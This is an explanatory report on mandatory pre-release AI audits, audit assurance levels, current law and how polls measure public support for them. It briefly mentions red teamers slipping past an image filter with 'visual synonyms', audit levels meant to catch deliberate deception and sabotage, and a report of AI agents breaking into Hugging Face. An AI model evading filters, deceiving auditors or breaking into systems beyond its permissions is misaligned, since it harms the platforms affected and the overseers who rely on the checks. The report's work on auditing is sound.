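# Public and Expert Attitudes to Mandatory AI Audits Before Release, and the Costs People Accept for Them

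## What is a mandatory pre-deployment AI audit, and where is one required?

A mandatory pre-deployment AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, that the law requires an auditor to complete before the system's release. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers already test them before release and sometimes invite outsiders to help. But as of December 2026, no US state or federal law requires an outside auditor to complete an audit before a model is released. The European Union comes closer to such a requirement with a code of practice that developers may choose to sign.

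Pollsters have asked about "testing", "audits" and "approval" as if the words were interchangeable. They describe quite different things.

### One model, four kinds of check

Imagine that a company finishes training a model called Heron in March and plans to sell access to it in June.

The company might start with red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. One tester might try to persuade Heron to explain how to grow a pathogen, while another tries to get it to delete a customer's files without permission. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chose the risks to probe, recruited people who knew those fields, decided which version of the model they would see, gave them instructions, and turned their findings into repeatable tests. Testers of its DALL-E image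 generators found that prompts using "visual synonyms" could get past the block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Red teaming produces a list of failures, but a short list can mean either that the model is safe or that the testers didn't think of enough ways to make it fail.

A capability evaluation measures what Heron can do. Evaluators might give it a hundred software flaws to exploit, record how often it succeeds, and compare the score with a limit in the company's safety policy. They can also compare the score with that of last year's model, which they can't do with a red teamer's anecdote.

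In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer examines whether the company's account of its own safety is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of such an audit. The audit it describes combines verification, which confirms that specific claims are true, with evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep access to information the public cannot see. Heron's auditor might rerun some of the company's hacking tests, read the record of the meeting that approved the June launch, and interview staff. Red teaming and capability scores can serve as evidence in an audit, but neither is an audit by itself, even when outsiders do the work.

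Government approval goes further, because a public authority decides whether Heron may go on sale. An auditor may have no power beyond writing a report, so the company could still launch Heron after its auditor found serious problems. People usually compare government approval of AI to drug approval. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since a 1937 disaster in which a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, made this comparison in spring 2026, when the administration was considering a formal review of new models. He wanted them released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*.

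### Four choices that one phrase can hide

"Safety testing before release" can describe many different policies. The testing may be voluntary or required by law, and it may be done by the company or an outsider. A bad result may lead only to a report, or it may stop the release. The testing may also happen before release, after it, or both. Respondents who say they support "safety testing before release" may therefore have different policies in mind.

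These choices can also be made separately in practice. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026. So a company can block its own release without being legally required to. A law can also require an audit without attaching any consequence to the result.

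Outside testing varies a great deal as well. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user. Participation was voluntary, and a few developers accounted for most of it. Confidential contracts let developers influence the timing, the scope and what the testers could publish, so testers working on those terms had limited independence.

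The timing of an audit involves a tradeoff. Testers who get a model before the developer has added safeguards can learn the worst it can do, but Ahmad and colleagues note that these findings may be obsolete by launch. Testers can fully assess the safeguards that users will meet, including the monitoring of misuse, only in the released product, when people are already using it. After launch, the developer may also connect a new tool or relax a filter without retraining the model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want reviews at release combined with continuing checks, which a rule that covers only the period before release would not require.

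### How deep an audit goes

Two audits of Heron could both end in a favourable report but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels vary by how much the auditor must take on the company's word.

Three terms describe how much access an auditor has to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings, including its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Gray-box access falls between the two.

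| Level | Typical duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with some safety filters switched off; selected internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; safety documentation, decision records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
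| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, Heron's auditor could report finding no sign, within the time and access allowed, that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. That is useful but reveals little about the company's other models. If the company is running a more dangerous model internally, a clean report on Heron would give a false picture of the company as a whole. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own test results are reproducible and that managers followed their release rules. The two highest levels are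 meant to rule out deliberate deception, and AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties.

The paper's cost figures are estimates given "with very high uncertainty". It recommends that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1, and that the few companies with the most advanced systems soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper counts a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first audits at that level. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, so they have a stake in the field's growth. Other experts doubt that audits can deliver what their supporters hope.

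The table's second column is the main one that matters for a release date. An AAL-1 audit could fit between March and June, but an AAL-2 audit might not. An AAL-3 audit is an ongoing relationship with the company, so completing it before release would have to mean something like having the auditors in place with no unresolved objection.

### How long testing takes in practice

There is no standard testing period, and public information on testing times is incomplete. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that OpenAI spent more than six months after training making GPT-4 safer before its public release, which is the best-known case of a long testing period. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that the company was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. The two periods aren't directly comparable,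 because the GPT-4 figure includes fixing problems as well as finding them. But they suggest that competition can shorten testing a lot when no rule sets a minimum.

Pressure of this kind has continued. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails seen by The New York Times showed OpenAI executives calling for faster model testing, and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. According to the same reporting, staff concerns about security went unheeded months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

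The delay an audit causes can also be shorter or longer than the audit itself. If Heron's auditor works alongside the company's own testers from March, a six-week audit may not delay the June launch at all. If the auditor must wait for the final version, the launch slips by six weeks, or longer if the audit finds a problem that needs fixing. A poll question that gives a fixed delay for an audit therefore covers only one of the possible cases.

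### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report disclosing the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a summary by the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The act backs these requirements with fines but does not require an outside audit.

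Illinois went further in July 2026. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This is a full mandatory third-party audit, but it happens once a year rather than before each release, so a company could release a model in June and be audited in October.

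Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. Brundage and colleagues report that this kind of testing by the American institute and its British counterpart has found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. The agreements do not let the institute block a release.

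A veto looked possible for a few weeks in spring 2026, while the White House was weighing the review that Hassett compared to drug approval. In June, it instead issued a milder executive order that set up an AI working group. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this as a step in the right direction but objected that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

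On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should maintain internal controls over their frontier models and have an internal team check them. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and a board committee should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems found. As Mascellino describes it, the accord doesn't require companies to wait for the auditor before releasing a model, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. The executives agreed to these measures instead of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally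 binding", and Duball noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The text leaves open the option of making the steps law later.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism seems fair.

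Rules elsewhere focus more on release. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public that could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. This is closer to government approval than to an independent audit. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but allows developers to run the evaluations themselves.

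The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as one way to comply with the Act, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to finish a risk assessment before putting a model on the European market, and to have qualified independent evaluators do part of the testing. They may skip the outside testing if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. A signatory's release can therefore depend on outside testing, but the company still chooses the evaluator and decides whether to release the model. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

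## How do researchers measure support for audits and the costs people will accept?

Surveys about audits can measure the share of people who support an audit as the pollster describes it, and how much that share drops when the pollster names a cost, such as a six-month delay. A single question measures only the share. To measure the drop, researchers need to randomly assign people to different wordings of the same question.

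The designs below are ordered roughly from least to most informative about costs. The example questions are invented, and all concern the same kind of audit.

### Questions with one wording

A plain support-or-oppose question mentions no cost:

> Would you support or oppose a law requiring an independent safety audit of the most powerful AI models before companies release them?

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of US adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Answers like these show that people like the idea of an audit, but not how long an audit they had in mind. The 89% may include some people who pictured a week of checks and others who pictured a year.

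Adding an "even if" clause turns this into a tradeoff question:

> Would you support or oppose a law requiring an independent safety audit of the most powerful AI models before companies release them, even if it slows the development of AI?

Suppose that 65% support the law. That figure measures support only with the cost named, and nobody knows how these respondents would have answered without the last clause. The 24-point gap between this result and Verasight's 89% doesn't measure how much the cost reduced support, because Verasight polled different people at a different time with different wording. Nor does the result mean that 65% of people accept the cost. Some people want AI to develop more slowly, so for them the clause describes a benefit.

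Some pollsters put both versions to the same people. Pew Research Center's *Public Struggles with Possible War in Iraq* (2003) collects several examples from the months before the Iraq war. In a CBS/New York Times poll, 70% approved of military action, but only 51% favored it when told to suppose substantial American casualties. In a Los Angeles Times poll, support fell from 58% to 42%. These people had already given an answer when the cost came up. Some will stand by it to look consistent, while others may take the follow-up as a hint to reconsider. Question order can affect answers even when nobody intends a hint. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2003 poll in which 45% favored legal agreements for same-sex couples when the question came right after one about same-sex marriage, and 37% when it did not.

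A pollster can also give an argument on each side:

> Supporters say an audit would catch dangerous flaws before a model reaches the public. Opponents say it would slow innovation. Would you support or oppose a law requiring an independent safety audit of the most powerful AI models before companies release them?

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters that used this format for a bill requiring safety tests before release. The arguments against the bill were that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Support was 71%, with 13% opposed and 16% not sure. This format is closer to a real political debate because people hear both sides. But it presents the cost as an opponent's claim, so a respondent who thinks the claim is false can support the bill without accepting any cost. An "even if" question presents the cost as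 a given. The answers also depend on how persuasive the pollster made each argument, and because this poll gave two arguments against the bill, the 13% may have opposed it for either reason.

A forced choice makes people pick between two policies:

> Which would you prefer?
> A: Companies must have an independent audit before releasing their most powerful models, and new models come out six months later.
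> B: Companies decide for themselves whether to have an audit, and new models come out without a delay.

Here the choice includes the cost, so people who choose A have at least put the audit ahead of the six months. But a forced choice doesn't show how many people like both options, and those people can switch sides after a small change in wording. During the pandemic, YouGov's *How we are asking about COVID return to normal* reported on an experiment with two statements that pollsters often present as alternatives: that people needed to learn to live with COVID, and that existing precautions should stay in place. When YouGov asked about each statement separately, 40% of US adults agreed with both.

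Support also depends on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the same June poll, found that 57% preferred banning new data centers in their community to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. Respondents were also choosing between two kinds of review when 65% preferred required government review of advanced models and 22% preferred voluntary review. They might have split differently if the alternative had been a faster release.

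### Split-sample experiments

In a split-sample experiment, a computer assigns each respondent at random to one wording. Half might get the plain question about an independent audit, while the other half get the same question with one clause added:

> ...even if the audit delays each release by six months?

Because chance decides who gets which version, the two groups should be alike in age, politics, attitudes to technology and everything else, apart from random variation. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the clause must have caused the difference.

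Pew gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of 611 people favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 25 points lower, at 43%, among another 607 people whose question added the words "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties".

Drops in support for AI audits may be much smaller, so the margin of error matters more. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with support p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin on the difference is:

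margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Suppose 500 people get each wording, and support is 71% without the cost and 65% with it:

margin = 1.96 × √[ (0.71 × 0.29)/500 + (0.65 × 0.35)/500 ] = 1.96 × 0.0294 ≈ 0.058

The drop is 6 points, plus or minus 5.8, so the true drop could plausibly be from 0.2 to 11.8 points. This is some evidence that the cost matters, but the effect could be trivial or large. For the Iraq question, the same formula gives 25 points, plus or minus 5.4, so that effect was clearly large.

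Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need. They choose the smallest drop they care about and the power they want, which is the chance that the experiment will detect a drop of that size if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 75% to 70%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

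The experiment needs about 2,500 people. With 1,000 people, or 500 per group, it would detect this drop in support only about 43% of the time. So if a survey of that size finds that a delay made "no significant difference", that is weak evidence that people don't mind the delay.

A split sample isolates the effect of the cost only if nothing else changes between versions. The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and that it used split-sample experiments for several topics. The 59% was for government testing focused on national security, and the 78% was for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. These are different policies in different question formats, so the 19-point gap isn't an effect of wording alone.

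### Conjoint experiments

A split sample usually tests one cost at a time. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. In the usual form, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes, each respondent completes one or more choice tasks. Each task presents two or more profiles, and a computer sets every feature of every profile at random. A task about audits might look like this:

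> Which proposal would you prefer?
> Proposal 1: An independent body audits each model. The audit delays release by six months.
> Proposal 2: The company audits its own models. The audit does not delay release.

In the next task, respondents might compare an independent audit without a delay to a company audit with one. Over many tasks, researchers can separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of the delay.

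Researchers often summarize the answers with marginal means. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose, averaged over all the other features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a conjoint experiment on AI regulation, writes it as MM = E[Y | X = l]. Y is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not, and X = l means that attribute X (say, the delay) took the value l (say, six months).

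Suppose respondents complete 200 tasks and so see 400 proposals:

| Auditor | Delay | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent body | None | 100 | 70 |
| Independent body | Six months | 100 | 58 |
| Company itself | None | 100 | 44 |
| Company itself | Six months | 100 | 28 |

The marginal mean is (58 + 28)/200 = 0.43 for a six-month delay and (70 + 44)/200 = 0.57 for no delay, so the delay lowers support for a proposal by 14 percentage points. The marginal mean is 128/200 = 0.64 for an independent auditor and 0.36 for the company, a difference of 28 points. In this invented public, the auditor's independence has twice the effect of a six-month delay, and proposals for a slow independent audit win more often than proposals for a quick company one.

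The 0.43 is the share of times people chose a proposal with a six-month delay over the alternative, not the share of people who support such a delay. People have to choose one of two proposals in each task, so the average is always 0.5. People who disliked every audit on the list could therefore produce the same table as people who liked them all. To measure the level of support, researchers have to ask about it separately, for example by having people rate each proposal.

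Many conjoint studies report how much a feature changes how often people choose an option, relative to a baseline. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, showed that the choice of baseline can change the apparent difference between groups. For example, Democrats might choose company, independent and government audits 30%, 60% and 60% of the time, and Republicans 40%, 40% and 70%. Relative to company audits, government audits gain 30 points in both parties, so the parties seem to agree. Relative to independent audits, government audits gain nothing among Democrats and 30 points among Republicans. Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing groups by their marginal means (here, 60% and 70% for government audits), because these don't depend on the baseline.

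Conjoint experiments also provide less information than their number of responses suggests. Five tasks completed by one person are less informative than one task completed by each of five people, because one person's answers tend to be similar. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns that limited statistical power becomes a worse problem when researchers compare subgroups.

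### Public consultation surveys

Most people have never thought about AI audits, so their answers to any of these questions may be first impressions. A public consultation survey gives them more to go on:

> [After a briefing on how AI companies test their models now, what an audit would involve and how long it could take, and after arguments for and against] Having considered all this, would you favor or oppose requiring an independent audit before release?

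The University of Maryland has asked about government testing and audits of AI using this kind of survey, in which respondents read a briefing and counterarguments before answering. The answers give a better idea of what people would think if they looked into the issue, and support that survives good counterarguments is probably more stable. But respondents who have read the briefing are no longer typical of the public, and their answers depend heavily on who wrote it. Measuring how much the briefing or the delay reduces support would also require a randomly assigned group to answer without the briefing, or with a version that left out the delay.

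### Who answers, and how

Many AI polls use opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take online surveys, often for rewards. These members may differ from people who would never sign up. Probability-based panels instead recruit from a random sample, typically of home addresses. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on such a panel, with 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July.

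Pollsters weight a sample so that it better matches the population. If people without a degree make up 60% of adults but 48% of respondents, each of their answers counts 60/48 = 1.25 times. The AI Policy Institute weighted its June sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting makes a poll less precise because some answers count more than others. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its sample of 1,007 people, compared with about 3.1 points for a simple random sample of that size. A simple random sample of roughly 540 people would also have a margin of 4.2 points.

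Weighting also can't correct for unmeasured differences. If people without a degree who join survey panels like technology more than those who don't join, counting them 1.25 times amplifies the error. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six samples of about 5,000 people each with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys, using the same weighting for all six. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for probability-based ones. For adults under 30, opt-in samples were off by 11.2 points on average. Much of the error seemed to come from "bogus respondents" who say yes to almost anything. About 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels.

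The AI Policy Institute notes that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar results. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, since YouGov's panel is also opt-in.

A split-sample experiment is less vulnerable to these problems because both groups come from the same panel, so much of the error cancels out, but not all of it. If 8% of respondents support everything and the cost lowers support by 10 points among the rest, the survey will record a drop of only 9.2 points. An opt-in experiment may also exaggerate how much a named cost matters. Langer Research Associates (2026) quotes research by Pape and Price that found smaller effects of question wording in probability panels than in opt-in ones.

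Even attentive people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which inflates support in questions like this:

> Do you agree or disagree? AI companies should not release their most powerful models until an independent auditor has checked them.

To detect this tendency, researchers can give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to release models without an audit. Hill and Roberts (2023) used such reversed questions to show that the tendency inflates estimates of belief in conspiracy theories, according to *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*. If 80% of one half agree that companies should wait for an auditor and 35% of the other half agree that they shouldn't have to, support for waiting is 80% by the first wording and at most 65% by the second. The true figure is probably in between. AI Policy Institute's agree-or-disagree statements about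 controlling AI drew between 82% and 86% agreement, more than any of its eight oversight framings. The topics differ, but the format may explain part of the gap.

Offering a "not sure" option also changes the measured level of support. Verasight's published figures for a question on disclosing test results, 89% in support and 11% opposed, include no undecided respondents. In AI Policy Institute's poll on a testing bill, 71% supported the bill, 13% opposed it and 16% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure raises support to 71/(71 + 13), or 85%. This removes most of the apparent gap between 89% and 71%, although the two questions concern different policies.

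Whether a survey offers a "don't know" option probably matters a lot for questions about audits. Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* reports experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries, which found that more people choose an explicit "don't know" option as questions become harder. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, which reports a US experiment, argues that the option can also change the estimated gaps between groups that know different amounts about politics. Some people will guess if the option is missing, while others who have a view will choose it to avoid the effort of answering. When researchers measure a drop in support, it matters most that every group gets the same options.

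### The ideal test of a delay

To find out how much delay people accept, researchers could describe one audit to everyone and vary only how long it holds up the release:

> Congress is considering a law that would require an independent body to audit the most powerful AI models before release. The auditor would check whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and companies could not release a model that failed. The audit would delay each model's release by [no time / one month / six months / one year]. Would you support or oppose this law, or are you not sure?

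A computer would pick the delay at random for each person. The wording states the delay as a fact, so people don't have to decide whether to believe an opponent. It also avoids "even if", which may suggest that the delay is a serious drawback. People in the group with no delay are told that there is none, because they may otherwise imagine one.

Suppose support for the law were 74% with no delay, then 73%, 66% and 57% as the delay grew from a month to a year. The differences between these figures would be drops caused by the delay. A month's delay would reduce support by only one point and a year's delay by 17 points, but a majority would still back the law.

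Detecting a 5-point difference between any two of the four groups would take about 1,250 people in each, or 5,000 in all. If weighting reduced precision as much as it seems to have done in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the survey would need more than 9,000. A fifth group could read the same description without the sentence about delay. If its support matched that of the one-month group, that would hint that people imagine a short delay when a question about audits doesn't mention one.

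## How many Americans support required testing when no cost is mentioned?

When pollsters mention no drawback, between 65% and 89% of Americans support required testing or review of advanced AI. Much of that range comes from differences in the answers people can choose. About nine in ten of those who take a side support a requirement when the poll asks only whether they are for or against it, but the share drops to about three-quarters when they can also choose voluntary testing.

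Most Americans supported some kind of oversight before ChatGPT was released. Zhang and Dafoe found in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that 82% of American adults thought in June 2018 that AI or robots needed careful management.

### Questions that ask people to be for or against

The 89% comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which 1,690 US adults answered on June 18 and 19. Verasight asked how strongly they supported or opposed a rule that outside evaluators, independent of the company, must review an AI company's most powerful systems before it deploys them. They could answer strongly support (53%), support (36%), oppose or strongly oppose. Verasight sells surveys to universities, news organizations and companies, but it ran this one for itself, and it doesn't present itself as a campaigner on AI policy. However, Anthropic and the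 US government were publicly disputing the safety of a new model at the time, which may have made outside review seem more urgent.

The question had no "not sure" option, which the same people often chose when other questions offered it. A third said they didn't know enough to judge the motives behind AI companies' own proposals for regulation, and 35% weren't sure whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes. Some of the 89% probably had no firm view on independent review either.

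YouGov offered a neutral option when it polled 1,000 Americans on May 7, 2026, about a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety. Among voters, 82% supported the proposal, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*. Opposition may have been so low partly because mild opponents could choose the neutral option. The institute is a family-policy think tank that favors testing before release and wants it to cover more than national security. In its poll, 88% of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% for their effect on children and families. Majorities also wanted evaluations for each of 11 specific harms, including harm to mental health and to the elderly.

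The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", a heavier burden than testing. The Bullfinch Group carried out the survey from September 6 to 11 for Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies. Of the 2,000 adults, 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. In the published questionnaire, this item follows one about whether people could soon use AI to develop weapons or blackmail users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, the earlier question may have increased the share who said yes.

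### Questions that offer an alternative

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit advocacy group, hired Morning Consult to poll 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, 2026. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% chose the statement that "independent security testing should be required by law" for the most advanced systems. Another 17% preferred companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The poll did not offer a "not sure" option. Rocco notes in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, the group's press release on the poll, that the group itself had just written to the White House recommending mandatory testing of frontier models and federal contracts only for companies that pass security reviews.

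The same 750 people were also asked whether they supported or opposed requiring independent third-party audits to verify that advanced systems are secure and pose no major national security risks. 85% were in favor, 7% were against and 8% were unsure. So at least 13% of the sample supported a legal requirement for audits but chose voluntary testing or no testing when those were options. Some may have wanted the law to cover only national security. Others may have agreed because audits sound sensible, without caring much whether the law requires them.

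The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulating advanced AI, has polled people on mandates versus voluntary review and on mandates versus no regulation. In the June 2026 poll of likely voters described in the previous section, respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, with 14% unsure. The institute's earlier poll, run for the news site Transformer, offered a much weaker alternative. AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the wording shown to 1,228 people between January 19 and 21. Under "safety mandates", companies would have to take safety and security measures, and could release a model only after a government board certified that they had "properly accounted for extreme risks". Under "no regulation", the makers of AI models would face no requirements, and users would be responsible for any illegal activity. Respondents preferred safety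 mandates by 73% to 7%, with 20% unsure.

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* presented the 73% as support for the package, including the board. But someone who wanted the security measures and had doubts about the board would probably still have chosen the package over no rules. When the alternative was a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 58% chose the same package, 20% chose the ban and 22% were unsure. The 58% probably understates support for certification, since most people who want a ban would presumably prefer certification to no rules.

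These polls are easier to compare without the neutral and unsure answers, which the last column below leaves out.

| Poll | Choice offered | For the requirement | Against it, or for an alternative | Neutral or unsure | Share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | Support or oppose White House vetting | 82% | 4% | 14% | 95% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 (Republicans) | Support or oppose required audits | 85% | 7% | 8% | 92% |
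| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% | 91% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Support or oppose required independent review | 89% | 11% | Not offered | 89% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Yes or no to required proof of safety | 76% | 12% | 12% | 86% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
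| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 (Republicans) | Required testing, voluntary testing or none | 71% | 29% | Not offered | 71% |

Excluding undecided respondents leaves the range 24 points wide, but it separates the polls into two groups. Support is 71% and 75% in the two questions with a voluntary option, and at least 86% in all the others. My best reading of this gap is that perhaps one American in seven likes the idea of testing but would be content to leave it to the companies. That estimate would be too precise if it rested on these comparisons alone, because the samples and policies differ, but it fits the 13% of Republicans who switched within a single poll.

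Leaving out the undecided also nearly eliminates the gap between two estimates of Republican support. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 62% of Republicans preferred required review and 14% were unsure, while the figure from Americans for Responsible Innovation was 71%. Among the Republicans in the institute's poll who took a side, 72% preferred the requirement.

Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 68% of voters would support a formal government review before release. That figure doesn't belong in this comparison because the question behind it, another item in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, mentioned red tape and slower innovation before asking voters to choose between formal review and light-touch oversight.

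### What the law would do, and who answers

Verasight's survey gives the clearest evidence on whether support depends on what the law requires, because the same people judged several laws on the same scale. Independent review had 89% support, with 53% strongly in favor. Giving the federal government the authority to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk" had 81% support, with 45% strongly in favor. So about 8% of adults would apparently accept a review but not a federal veto. The survey doesn't show whether they dislike the veto itself or the federal government.

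Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to compare forms of government control more directly. Half of its Republican respondents preferred a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines, 41% said the government must approve AI systems before release, and 9% chose neither. But the FDA also decides whether a medicine may go on sale, so the two main options overlap. Respondents who wanted something milder had to choose "neither".

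The AI Policy Institute's two polls suggest that certification by a board makes little difference to support. In June 2026 the institute again asked people to choose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation, but this time it didn't mention a board. Respondents chose the measures by 78% to 8%. That is 91% of those who took a side, the same share as in January 2025. The rise in support from 73% to 78% therefore reflects fewer undecided people, not a shift between the two sides. The undecided share may have fallen only because the later poll was limited to likely voters, who tend to have more opinions about policy.

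Polls of registered voters probably overstate support among all adults, but only by a few points, since most adults are registered. In Demand Progress's survey, support for proof of safety was 76% among all 2,000 adults and 79% among the 1,700 who were registered, which implies very roughly 60% among the 300 who weren't. Verasight has also found that support for AI regulation rises with political engagement.

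### Party

Democrats usually support testing a little more than Republicans do. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review. In the June poll by AI Policy Institute (2026), 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferred required to voluntary review. That 8-point gap could be chance, because its margin of error is between 9 and 10 points if weighting reduces precision as much within each party as in the whole sample.

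The partisan gap reversed when the proposal came from the White House. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported the White House's vetting plan. The same two groups were equally supportive of testing for national security and family well-being when the White House wasn't mentioned.

Naming a politician can change support for a policy, as an experiment in Verasight's June survey shows. Everyone read about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, but only a random half were told that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, 59% supported the proposal without his name and 48% with it. Stock transfers are far more radical than safety tests, so the effect on testing may be smaller. Still, President Trump's apparent interest in testing probably contributed to Republican support for it in May 2026.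 The executive order of June 2 then asked developers to submit their models voluntarily, so Republicans who preferred voluntary review in the AI Policy Institute's later survey were agreeing with their president.

The parties are much further apart on regulation in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July 2026 survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Part of this 22-point gap may reflect views of the Trump administration, since respondents were judging what the government had done rather than whether testing should be required.

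### Age, gender and AI use

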